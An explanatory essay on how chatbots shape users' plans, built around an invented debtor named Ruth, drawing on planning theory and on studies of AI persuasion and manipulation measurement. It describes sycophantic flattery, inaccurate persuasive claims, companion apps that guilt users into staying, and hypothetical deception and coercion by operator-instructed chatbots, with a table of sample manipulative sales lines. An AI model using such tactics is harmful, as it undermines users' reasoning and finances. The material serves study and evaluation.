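# How conversational AI influences and manipulates users' plans

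## What does it mean to influence someone's plans?

People ask conversational AI systems, or chatbots, what to buy, how to manage money, which job to take and whom to confront, and some change their plans during the conversation. The change can come from sound advice, manipulation, or something in between.

Ruth, an invented user, is the example throughout. At the start of January she owes £3,000 on a credit card. She plans to clear the debt by June in six payments of £500, to keep her old laptop, and to save £200 a month in the meantime. The laptop has become slow, and she asks a chatbot why.

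The conversation could change several things about Ruth. Her beliefs are true or false, such as her belief that the laptop is slow because it is old. Her preferences rank outcomes. She would rather have a fast computer than a slow one, and would rather be out of debt than have either. Her goal is the outcome she is working towards, a card balance of zero. An intention is a commitment to do something, such as paying £500 on the first of the month. Her plan is her commitment to the goal together with the steps, timing and limits by which she means to reach it. She makes a decision when she settles a question, and this creates an intention. For example, having decided against a new laptop, she intends to keep the one she has.

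Wanting to do something is different from intending to do it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that people often intend to exercise without wanting to. Most philosophers would add that these people do want to exercise in the weak sense of being moved to do it, and lack only the appetite, a qualification the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes in its entry on intention. The gap is wider when someone wants something without intending to get it. Ruth may want a new laptop more than anything else in the shop and have no intention of buying one. Wishes can also conflict without causing a problem. In Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says*, the philosopher Michael Bratman gives the example of someone who wishes to be a millionaire but also wishes not to spend much time earning money.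 Ruth can wish for both the laptop and an end to her debt, but she cannot sensibly plan to spend the same £500 on both.

### Bratman's planning theory

Bratman built an account of intention on this difference. Many philosophers had explained an intention as a desire joined to a belief. On that view, a woman raises her arm intending to hail a cab because she wants a cab and believes that raising her arm will get her one. Bratman (1987) instead treated intentions as elements of larger, unfinished plans. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he asks why people form intentions about the future at all, when they could decide what to do as each situation arises. One reason is that deliberation takes time and effort, so people settle some matters in advance. The other is that they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Ruth does not want to reconsider the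 card payment every payday, and she can promise her sister a holiday in July only because she expects the debt to be gone by then.

Bratman gives the example of a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. He intends to take it but still has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. His other plans rule out some of the options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because it would clash with meeting an old friend, which leaves a cab or a bus. He then weighs speed and convenience against cost. He reasons this way because his plans must be consistent, meaning that he could carry them all out if his beliefs are true, and because he must work out the means in time to act.

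Intentions also resist reconsideration. Bratman imagines having chosen the theatre over a piano concert, then arriving to find that the tickets cost more than he had thought, or learning on the way that a string quartet is playing too. Either discovery might prompt him to reconsider, but neither requires him to. He would have to reconsider if he came to believe that he could not get in at all. Reconsidering takes time and can disrupt other arrangements, so it can be reasonable to see the play even if a fresh comparison would have favoured the quartet. People also seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider. That depends mostly on habit and on what happens to catch their attention.

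Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. Its compatibility filter discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans. Its filter override brings an incompatible option back for consideration when it matches a problem or opportunity that the designer has made the agent sensitive to. If the override is too sensitive, the agent's plans no longer limit what it has to think about, but if it is not sensitive enough, the agent misses changes that matter. Ruth's filter would normally discard "buy a new laptop". A warning that her old one is about to die could trigger the override, and she would then reconsider a question she had settled in January.

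This is why changing someone's plan has more consequences than changing their opinion. If the conversation only leaves Ruth thinking that new laptops are better value than she had supposed, she can go on paying off her card as before. But if she decides to buy a £900 laptop on the card, she will owe £3,900 before interest. At £500 a month, she would finish paying in August, after the holiday she promised her sister. To finish by June, she would have to pay £650 a month, which would cut her monthly saving to £50. Having decided to buy, she will next ask which model and warranty to choose. And since people do not usually reopen what they have settled, she is now unlikely to reconsider the purchase, as she was with her earlier decision not to buy.

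The contrast is one of degree, since some beliefs do unsettle a plan at once. If Ruth becomes convinced that the laptop cannot last until June, she can no longer rationally intend to keep it until then. The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given present beliefs, which would leave little reason to stick to it once those beliefs prove wrong. Bratman replies that this overlooks the value of stability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his critics ask the harder question of whether the general usefulness of holding to plans makes it rational to hold to a particular plan when a fresh look would favour another. Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, regard the supposed requirements of coherence as a myth. But these disputes are about whether people ought to keep to their plans, and the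 argument about Ruth depends only on the weaker claim that people mostly do.

### The parts of a plan

Plan-level influence is a change in a person's goal, steps, timing, limits or final decision that would not have happened without the conversation. It also includes changes to which options the person considers and who decides, because both shape the final decision. Each row below shows a change to one part of Ruth's plan.

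| Part | Ruth's plan in January | One altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Clear the £3,000 card debt | Build up £3,000 in savings and pay only the minimum on the card |
| Steps | Pay £500 a month from her wages | Move the debt to an interest-free card first, then pay £500 a month |
| Options considered | Put up with the slow laptop or have it repaired | Compare three new laptops, with repair no longer on the list |
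| Timing | Finish by June | Finish by September, at about £333 a month |
| Limits | No new laptop; £200 a month into savings | No new laptop; £50 a month into savings |
| Who decides | Ruth, each payday | Ruth pays whatever sum the chatbot recommends that month |

Ruth's bank statements would show a later date or a smaller saving, but they might not show a shorter list of options. If the sum stayed at £500, they also wouldn't show that she had got into the habit of letting the chatbot choose it.

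Filling in a plan also differs from overturning one. Bratman and colleagues observe that people often fix an end and leave the means for later, such as when someone decides to buy a book before deciding which credit card to use. Ruth likewise decided in January to keep the laptop but left open whether to put up with its slowness or have it repaired. If she deletes old files at the chatbot's suggestion, she adds a step to her plan without changing anything she had decided.

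### How a chatbot comes to give its answer

A developer makes a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, software adjusts a neural network's many internal numbers until the network is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast collection of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but has no settled way of answering a question, so the developer then tunes it on conversations. People compare alternative replies and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give replies that score well. Developers may also write down principles, about honesty for example, and use a model to grade replies against them, so that people don't have to rate every one. Finally, the operator, the company or person who deploys the chatbot, writes standing instructions that the model receives before the user's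 first message. A laptop retailer might use them to ask for a friendly tone or a mention of this week's offers, and Ruth would not ordinarily see them.

### Persuasion, manipulation and related terms

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion works through reasons the person can examine. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of how to test AI models, adds that such persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. If a chatbot tells Ruth that a nearly full disk is slowing her laptop and explains where to check, she can look for herself before she changes anything.

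A working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Philosophers dispute whether it also requires someone who intends to do this. Suppose the chatbot answers Ruth's question by telling her that people who put up with laptops like hers never get anywhere, and keeps warning her that hers will fail one morning with all her photographs on it. She learns nothing about why the laptop is slow, but shame and exaggerated fear might sway her.

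There is no generally accepted definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Tonya, who plans to do one thing, and Irving, who wants her to do another and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might then charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty or lead her to doubt her own judgement. One family of theories holds that manipulation bypasses reason. A strict reading of this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine them, but none of Irving's tactics. A loose reading includes graphic warnings about smoking, which are not obviously manipulative. Theories that equate manipulation with trickery explain how Iago works on Othello but have trouble with nagging, which is seldom a trick. Theories that equate it with pressure explain nagging but not quiet misdirection. The phrase "gets round or weakens"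 covers both trickery and pressure, though it leaves some hard cases at the edges.

Some evidence also supports testing chatbots separately for rational persuasion and manipulation. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared eight ways of measuring how persuasive language models are. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. Part of the gap arises because some of the more capable models decline manipulative tasks. On one of the three manipulation tests, which asks models to argue for a false claim, the ranking followed general capability once the researchers counted only the attempts in which a model argued as asked.

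Deception is the deliberate creation of a false belief. A retailer deceives Ruth if it instructs its chatbot to tell her that her laptop no longer receives security updates when the retailer knows that it does. If the chatbot had the end date for updates wrong by mistake, Ruth would be just as misled, but this wouldn't be deception because nobody intended to mislead her.

In the philosopher Robert Nozick's analysis, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one party coerces another by credibly threatening to make an action less desirable, so that the other refrains partly for that reason. Suppose Ruth keeps her budget in the chatbot's storage, and the operator has the chatbot tell her it will lock the file unless she replaces her laptop. If she replaces it to save the file, the operator has coerced her. A discount for buying today is an offer rather than a threat,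 and the encyclopedia's definition also excludes mere disapproval and wheedling.

*A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) traces the term "nudge" to the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it for a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters behaviour while forbidding no option and leaving economic incentives largely unchanged. If the chatbot lists "replace the laptop" first and "delete old files" fifth, and Ruth reads only the top of the list, the order has nudged her. Defenders of nudging point out that some option has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this does not excuse every nudge, just as a man who cannot avoid bumping into people on a crowded train is still wrong to use the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Whether a particular nudge is manipulative depends on how it affects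 the person's thinking, and philosophers disagree about which psychological mechanisms count as manipulation.

Influencing someone isn't wrong in itself. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) cites Sunstein's example of a passenger who warns the driver about an obstacle, which nobody would object to. Similarly, Ruth's chatbot might point out that her card charges 24% interest while her savings earn 4%, so over a year £200 of card debt costs her £48 and £200 in savings earns her £8. She checks the rates, decides she can manage without the extra savings for a few months, and pays £700 a month towards the card, which she will finish paying off in May. The advice has changed her steps, her timing and one of her limits, and she could check every figure in it. A manipulative conversation, however, might not change her plan at all. If her laptop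 were failing and she needed it for work, a chatbot could frighten her so badly about new debt that she stuck to the plan she made in January.

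## How can a conversation change what a person plans to do?

Ruth has asked only why her laptop is slow, but the answer can still affect her goal, her options, her timing or her limits in several ways. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, mapped many of these mechanisms by reviewing research in psychology, behavioural science and human–computer interaction and by holding workshops with academics. They describe the map as a starting point. They included a mechanism if earlier research linked it to persuasion, and some of that research concerns persuasion by other people or by much simpler machines. A mechanism's inclusion therefore doesn't show how much a present-day chatbot could use it to change someone's plan.

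### Restating the goal and ranking priorities

Chatbots often begin by restating the user's problem. Suppose Ruth types that her laptop takes ten minutes to start, and the reply opens, "So you're looking for a computer that can keep up with you." She had asked about a fault, but the reply gives her a new goal. If she doesn't object, the rest of the conversation will be about how to reach that goal, even though the chatbot has offered no argument for her to examine. A restatement can also protect a plan. If Ruth had mentioned her debt, "You want it to start faster without spending anything before June" would have reminded her of her spending limit.

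When a chatbot ranks a person's priorities, it changes the limits their plan has to fit. If Ruth buys the £900 laptop on the card, she can keep her June date or her full monthly saving, but not both. She has never had to decide which matters more. A chatbot that draws up a new budget must put one first, and she might accept the budget without noticing that the chatbot made that choice for her.

An experimenter could isolate either route by giving two groups the same facts and options, changing only the restatement or the order of priorities, and comparing their plans afterward. The closest entry on El-Sayed and colleagues' map is reference-point framing, which means choosing the starting point against which someone judges an outcome. They also cite psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Ruth may therefore react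 more strongly to hearing that she loses an hour a week to her old laptop than to hearing that a new one would save her an hour.

### Choosing and ordering the options

A chatbot might show Ruth three laptops where a shop's website would give her a long list, and she can't easily see what it left out. El-Sayed and colleagues group several such techniques under changes to the choice environment. Anchoring uses one figure to affect how the next is judged, so that £900 looks modest after a £1,800 model. A decoy is an option that makes another look better, such as an £880 laptop with half the memory of the £900 one. A default takes effect unless the person objects. If the chatbot says "I'll assume you want the three-year warranty" and Ruth doesn't reply to that, the warranty becomes part of her plan. Cherry-picking leaves out whatever favours another choice, which here might be a £40 repair.

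These techniques change which options Ruth considers, or how they compare, before she starts weighing them. A shopping assistant instructed to sell can use any of the techniques. A one-sided recommendation usually changes the options, their order and the facts together, so a test of order alone would have to show everyone the same laptops with the same descriptions and shuffle only their positions.

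### Selecting facts about consequences

Facts about what will happen can change any part of a plan. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) studied this route in three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with language models about political issues. The experiments used 19 models and covered 707 issues. The model argued for a position that the researchers had chosen in advance, in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

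The researchers assigned the models one of eight prompts at random. Models given a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points relative to the control group. Models prompted to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points, or 27% more. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion were less persuasive than the basic prompt, including moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This association is weaker evidence than the comparison of prompts, because the researchers randomised the prompts but not the number of claims, and conversations with more claims may differ in other ways.

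The added claims were often wrong. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed closely with professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under the other prompts, but only 62% were under the prompt to use facts. However, the errors don't seem to be why the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. If a chatbot gave Ruth fifteen reasons to replace her laptop, the number of reasons might sway her even if several were false.

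Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found a similar pattern in elections. Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with models that argued for a candidate, and the conversations changed both their attitudes and their voting intentions, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Facts and evidence, such as arguments about policy, persuaded people more than arguments about personality, according to a Japanese press release from Nature Asia (2025). In all three countries, models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions in its English release that the effects might not recur in real political settings.

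Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions, and Lin and colleagues measured attitudes to candidates and voting preferences. A voting intention is closer to a plan than an opinion is, but neither experiment asked people to decide about their own money, work or relationships. An average shift of ten points also doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. The effects of a changed plan can outlast the change of opinion behind it. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained. If Ruth's enthusiasm for new laptops faded at that rate, she would still owe the £900 she spent on the first evening.

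Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI might outdo even elite human persuaders because it can produce information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) then compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive, though the study again measured people's attitudes on social and political issues.

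### Scripts, schedules and small commitments

People who have decided to do something may not have worked out how, so a chatbot can change the steps and timing of their plan. For example, Ruth might accept that she should ask her sister to move the July holiday, but delay asking for weeks because she can't think how to word the message. Some people already ask chatbots to write difficult personal messages. If Ruth does this, the chatbot can also suggest sending the message tonight, and she may act before she has had second thoughts.

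Some people act on what chatbots tell them. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 had followed the advice and 12 had cross-checked it, and both rates were lower than for search engines or health websites. The survey can't show whether ready-made wording or a timetable makes action more likely. Testing that would require a trial in which everyone receives the same recommendation but only half also receive the wording or timetable.

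A conversation can also change a plan gradually. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that in long exchanges persuasion can happen in "small and sometimes unnoticeable increments". Ruth might agree that her laptop is slow, then agree to look at some prices, then name the most she would spend if she ever did replace it. A few questions later she is choosing between two laptops, although she never decided to drop her January rule against buying one. She treats each answer she has given as settled when the next question comes.

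Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. But someone who talks to a model for several turns receives more information and also has more chances to agree, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of small commitments.

### Praise and a friendly tone

Praise can make a person less likely to reconsider a plan, even if it changes nothing in the plan itself. Suppose Ruth mentions, half joking, that she could put a new laptop on the card, and the chatbot replies, "That's a smart investment in yourself." She had been about to raise a doubt and now doesn't. Praise can also keep a person following a plan that was sensible but no longer is. If Ruth's employer cuts her hours in March, she needs to reconsider the £500 payments, and compliments on her discipline won't help her do that. Sycophancy, a model's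 tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is inaccurate, can produce such praise without any instruction from the operator.

El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Fogg and Nass in which praise from a computer, even when insincere, gave people a better opinion of the interaction under some conditions. They also call for more research on praise. A person can enjoy a conversation and still review the plan carefully afterwards, so a direct test would have to measure whether people reconsider. Researchers could praise some people's plans and not others', give everyone the same bad news, and compare how many in each group revise their plans.

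A friendly tone may also make people less critical of what they read. In September 2026 several outlets reported that a chatty health bot had led people to trust false advice, based on an experiment in *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication). The 477 adults in the experiment were told they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information. One of its claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

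The dialogue was scripted, and the versions differed only in conversational style. The more conversational version greeted participants, made small talk, referred back to earlier details and showed its replies letter by letter, according to a Russian news report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026). These features raised trust by weakening people's assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of judgement. They did not make people see the assistant as more accurate or objective.

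Liao and Sundar also varied whether participants could verify the answers. Those who checked found the information less credible, while a notice about verification made little difference. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to check, 61 did. The experiment measured trust and credibility, and participants did not have to choose a treatment. Yazan (2026) similarly found that when people could search the web during the task, a warm style made them more likely to agree with a chatbot that was wrong.

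### Emotional pressure

Pressure can act on any part of a plan. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tests for eight cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' taxonomy. Its researchers chose these cues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The examples below show how a chatbot might use each cue to sell Ruth a laptop.

| Cue | What it does | Example |
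|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Makes a choice feel like a wrong done to someone | "Your sister can never reach you on that thing. Doesn't she deserve better?" |
| Fear | Dwells on a danger or exaggerates it | "If it dies before a deadline, you could lose your job." |
| Othering and maligning | Sets the user against a person or group | "Repair shops prey on people like you." |
| Doubt about one's surroundings | Makes the people and sources around the user seem untrustworthy | "You can't believe what your family or the review sites tell you." |
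| Doubt about one's perception | Makes the user distrust their own senses, memory or judgement | "It wasn't fine last week. You just didn't notice." |
| False promises | Guarantees a benefit without grounds | "A new one will pay for itself by March." |
| Social conformity pressure | Treats what others do as a reason to follow | "Nobody in your line of work still uses one of these." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Invents a deadline or a shortage | "There are only two left at this price." |

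In conversations about public policy, participants were less likely to move towards the model's position or act on it when the model appealed to fear or guilt. Their beliefs changed more when it maligned other people or raised doubts about the participant's surroundings. But the experimenters didn't assign individual cues at random, and the model may have used fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting. The analysis was also exploratory and didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the associations could be due to chance.

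In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied a very simple plan, ending a conversation with a chatbot, and assigned their messages at random. They first looked at how often people say goodbye to chatbots, and found a farewell in about 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two more recent collections.

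The researchers then audited six companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times for each app. Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies contained emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot claimed to need company, demanded an answer or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving.

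To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie responded with either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time stayed | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
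| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hint of something left to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger led people to write more after all five replies, often to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

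These are changes in timing, and most are small. The researchers had told participants when to say goodbye, so leaving was not entirely the participants' own plan. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. Many stayed only to be polite. In a separate test, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and imagined using the app. They rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but were no more inclined to give up the app. The app's maker therefore had little commercial reason to drop the hint, which was the tactic that kept people longest.

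### Memory and personal data

A chatbot that remembers Ruth's debt, her job and her promise to her sister can choose the facts or fears most likely to influence her. This tailoring changes a plan only by making one of the other routes more effective. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation itself, and give the example of offering someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break. They also warn that it could direct frightening messages at people prone to anxiety.

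Personalisation had a small measured benefit in political conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and an explanation of it. They trained others on data that also included details such as age, gender and party, or used such data to select the most promising reply. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, while prompting models to use facts added more than two.

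Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reached a more favourable conclusion from studies with a total of 1,788 participants. In the first, an earlier OpenAI model wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for an outgoing person and one for a reserved person, and 120 people indicated which they found more effective. More extraverted people leaned towards the advertisement for extraverts. The same pattern held for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. A second study with 471 people repeated the result, and telling participants that an AI had tailored the advertisements to personality made no detectable difference.

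The two sets of results are compatible. Matz and colleagues' first studies compared a message that suited the reader's personality with one written for the opposite personality, and asked which worked better. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised conversations with ordinary ones and measured how far opinions moved. A person can prefer one advertisement to another without wanting the advertised phone any more than before. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* likewise found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their personality, but those ratings are judgements about the message rather than measures of opinion change.

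*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers also disagree about whether different groups respond differently to the same message, as such targeting assumes. In an earlier study, Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage in tailoring political messages to people's demographic details. But in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they say they expect other studies to find one, since they had tested only one model with one way of prompting it. Hackenburg and colleagues' later experiments also gave the models little to remember, whereas a chatbot Ruth had used for months might have a record of her payday, her savings and which warnings had worried her before.

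## How can anyone tell that the conversation changed the plan?

Suppose Ruth orders a £900 laptop the day after she talks to the chatbot. The conversation may have changed her plan, but her old laptop might also have failed that morning, or she might have been about to give in anyway. Nobody can rerun her day without the conversation, so researchers compare groups of people. They record everyone's plan, assign people at random to a conversation or a control group, and record the plans again. They can then offer people a chance to act on the new plan by giving up something they value, and check weeks later what they did.

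The finance experiment in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* included every step but the last. In the British version, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. Some then discussed the choice with a model instructed to favour one of the funds, while a control group read cards that also favoured one. Everyone divided the money again. The researchers then offered participants a consultation with a financial adviser and let them stake a £1 bonus on the strategy they had chosen.

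### Recording the plan beforehand

Recording people's original plans makes it possible to tell those who changed their minds from those who had already decided. Without that record, Ruth would look the same as someone who had meant to buy a laptop all along. The record also makes a trial more precise, because what people intend at the start predicts much of what they do at the end. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some named a provisional amount, then discussed the decision with ChatGPT or another person. The provisional amount strongly predicted their final one.

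But asking people about their plans before the conversation may affect the result. If Ruth tells a researcher that she will keep her laptop, she might stick to that to seem consistent, and the trial would then underestimate how much the chatbot influences people who weren't asked. Asking can also create part of the plan. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form a preference when someone asks for it. If a questionnaire made Ruth rank her June date against her monthly saving, she would decide which mattered more before the chatbot could influence her choice.

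The measured effects of asking are small. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found that asking people whether they would do something made them slightly more likely to do it, by 0.24 standard deviations. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) found an effect of 0.06 across 43 randomised trials. The six trials with protocols published in advance showed no sign of an effect. These reviews don't directly answer the worry about Ruth, because they measured whether being asked changed what people did, not how well they resisted persuasion. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, cites work by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston that found concern about the pressure to seem consistent to be overstated.

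Questioning one group and not the other is a larger problem. Maier and colleagues asked for a provisional amount only from people who were about to receive advice. This doesn't affect their comparison of AI with human advice, but any comparison with the group that got no advice mixes the effect of the conversation with the effect of naming a sum. In *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, French, Miles and colleagues (2021) recommend identical measurements in every group. Where the risk of bias is serious, they suggest a Solomon four-group design, in which half of each group states a plan beforehand and half does not. If the chatbot moved the people who hadn't stated a plan by 25 points and the others by 20, stating a plan would have made it somewhat harder to change.

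### Choosing the control group

Comparing people's plans before and after a conversation cannot show what caused a change. As *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* explains, behavioural scientists began using control groups about a century ago because people also change through outside events, the passage of time and the measurement itself. Extreme answers also tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. These effects should be equal in the control group and the group that talks to the AI. People also need to be assigned to the groups at random, because those who choose to ask a chatbot about laptops are probably closer to buying one than those who don't.

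What a trial measures depends on what its control group does. Maier and colleagues' control group simply made the decision, so a difference could have come from the advice or from the extra minutes spent thinking. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, which removes the effect of chatting itself. The finance experiment compared the chatbot with cards that were themselves one-sided, so even if the chatbot had moved people no further than the cards did, both might have changed many plans.

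In some studies, every group talks to the AI. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three comparably good stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. For half the participants, the AI fitted its arguments to their circumstances and values. In that half, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The 24-point difference is an effect of personalisation. Because everyone talked to the AI, we can't tell how many of the 35.0% would have changed their ranking just from looking at the stocks a second time.

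### Recording the plan afterwards, and observing what people do

The second record should use the same questions as the first, because a difference caused by new wording could be mistaken for a change of plan. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. *Out of the Loop Again* cites an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson that found little evidence of this. Still, Ruth can tell a researcher that she now intends to buy a laptop without committing to it, and she may never buy one.

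An action that takes some effort is better evidence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. In the second of two experiments, people were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one. The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The researchers compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link between the two effects. Still, measuring attitudes alone would have been a poor guide to who signed.

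People can also find advice convincing without clearly acting on it. Maier and colleagues found that people rated the AI's advice as far more convincing than advice from another person, yet the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Actions can mislead too, because giving a signature or staking £1 is a much smaller commitment than buying a laptop, and experimenters can't ethically let a chatbot talk people into serious losses.

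Following up with people shows whether the change lasted and whether they acted on it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and contacted them again two to three weeks later. About 95% responded, which matters because results can be skewed if people who regret their decision stop answering. Of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group that had chatted about hobbies. Discussing a personal problem therefore accounts for at most about 16 percentage points of the 75.6%, and even that estimate compares different kinds of advice. The answers were also self-reported, and someone who was already going to see a doctor could truthfully say they had followed advice to see one.

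If the experiment involved deception, the researchers have to decide when to reveal it. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes an experiment in three countries that used false items and did not explain the deception until after a follow-up a week later. An earlier explanation would have acted as a second correction. In a trial about laptops, people could spend £900 during the same delay because of a claim the researchers knew was false.

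### Writing a plan as a set

To count changes consistently, researchers need a standard way to write plans down. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, offer one in IntentFlux, a set of test tasks for AI assistants. They treat what a user wants as a set of separate goals, G, and allow three edits:

- Add(g) puts in a new item, so that G becomes G ∪ {g}.
- Delete(g) takes an item out, so that G becomes G ∖ {g}.
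- Replace(g, g′) exchanges one item for another, so that G becomes (G ∖ {g}) ∪ {g′}.

Ruth's January plan is G₀ = {clear the card by June, pay £500 a month, save £200 a month, keep the old laptop}. After she orders the new laptop on her card, her plan is G₁ = {clear the card by August, pay £500 a month, save £200 a month, buy a £900 laptop}. Two replacements turn the first plan into the second.

*Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a test for whether a user has withdrawn a commitment. The paper studies systems that turn ordinary questions into database queries. Its test compares the user's commitments before a message, S_pre, with those afterwards, S_post, and counts a change as drift only when S_pre ⊈ S_post, meaning that at least one earlier commitment is missing from the later set. Ruth's new plan counts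 as drift because it no longer includes "keep the old laptop" and "clear the card by June". If she had only filled in the plan by adding "delete old files", all four January items would still be there and the test would find no drift.

Both teams built these tools to help assistants follow users who change their minds, so using them to detect influence is an adaptation. In both benchmarks, the researchers wrote the changes of mind into the dialogues, so they didn't need to ask what caused them. The notation records a change, but only the comparison with a control group can show that the conversation caused it.

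The count also doesn't show how much each change matters. Raising the card payment from £500 to £501 is a replacement, just like abandoning the debt plan. An addition can matter more than a withdrawal, for instance if Ruth adds "pay whatever the chatbot recommends". Options she never considered don't appear unless the researchers list them separately. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the plan into items, so the people who code the plans should follow fixed rules and not know which group each plan came from. Software could help them, with supervision. The 12 language models that Liu and colleagues tested registered a withdrawal at least 94.9% of the time, but produced a correct new query in only about half of cases, partly because of errors in identifying which commitment the user was dropping.

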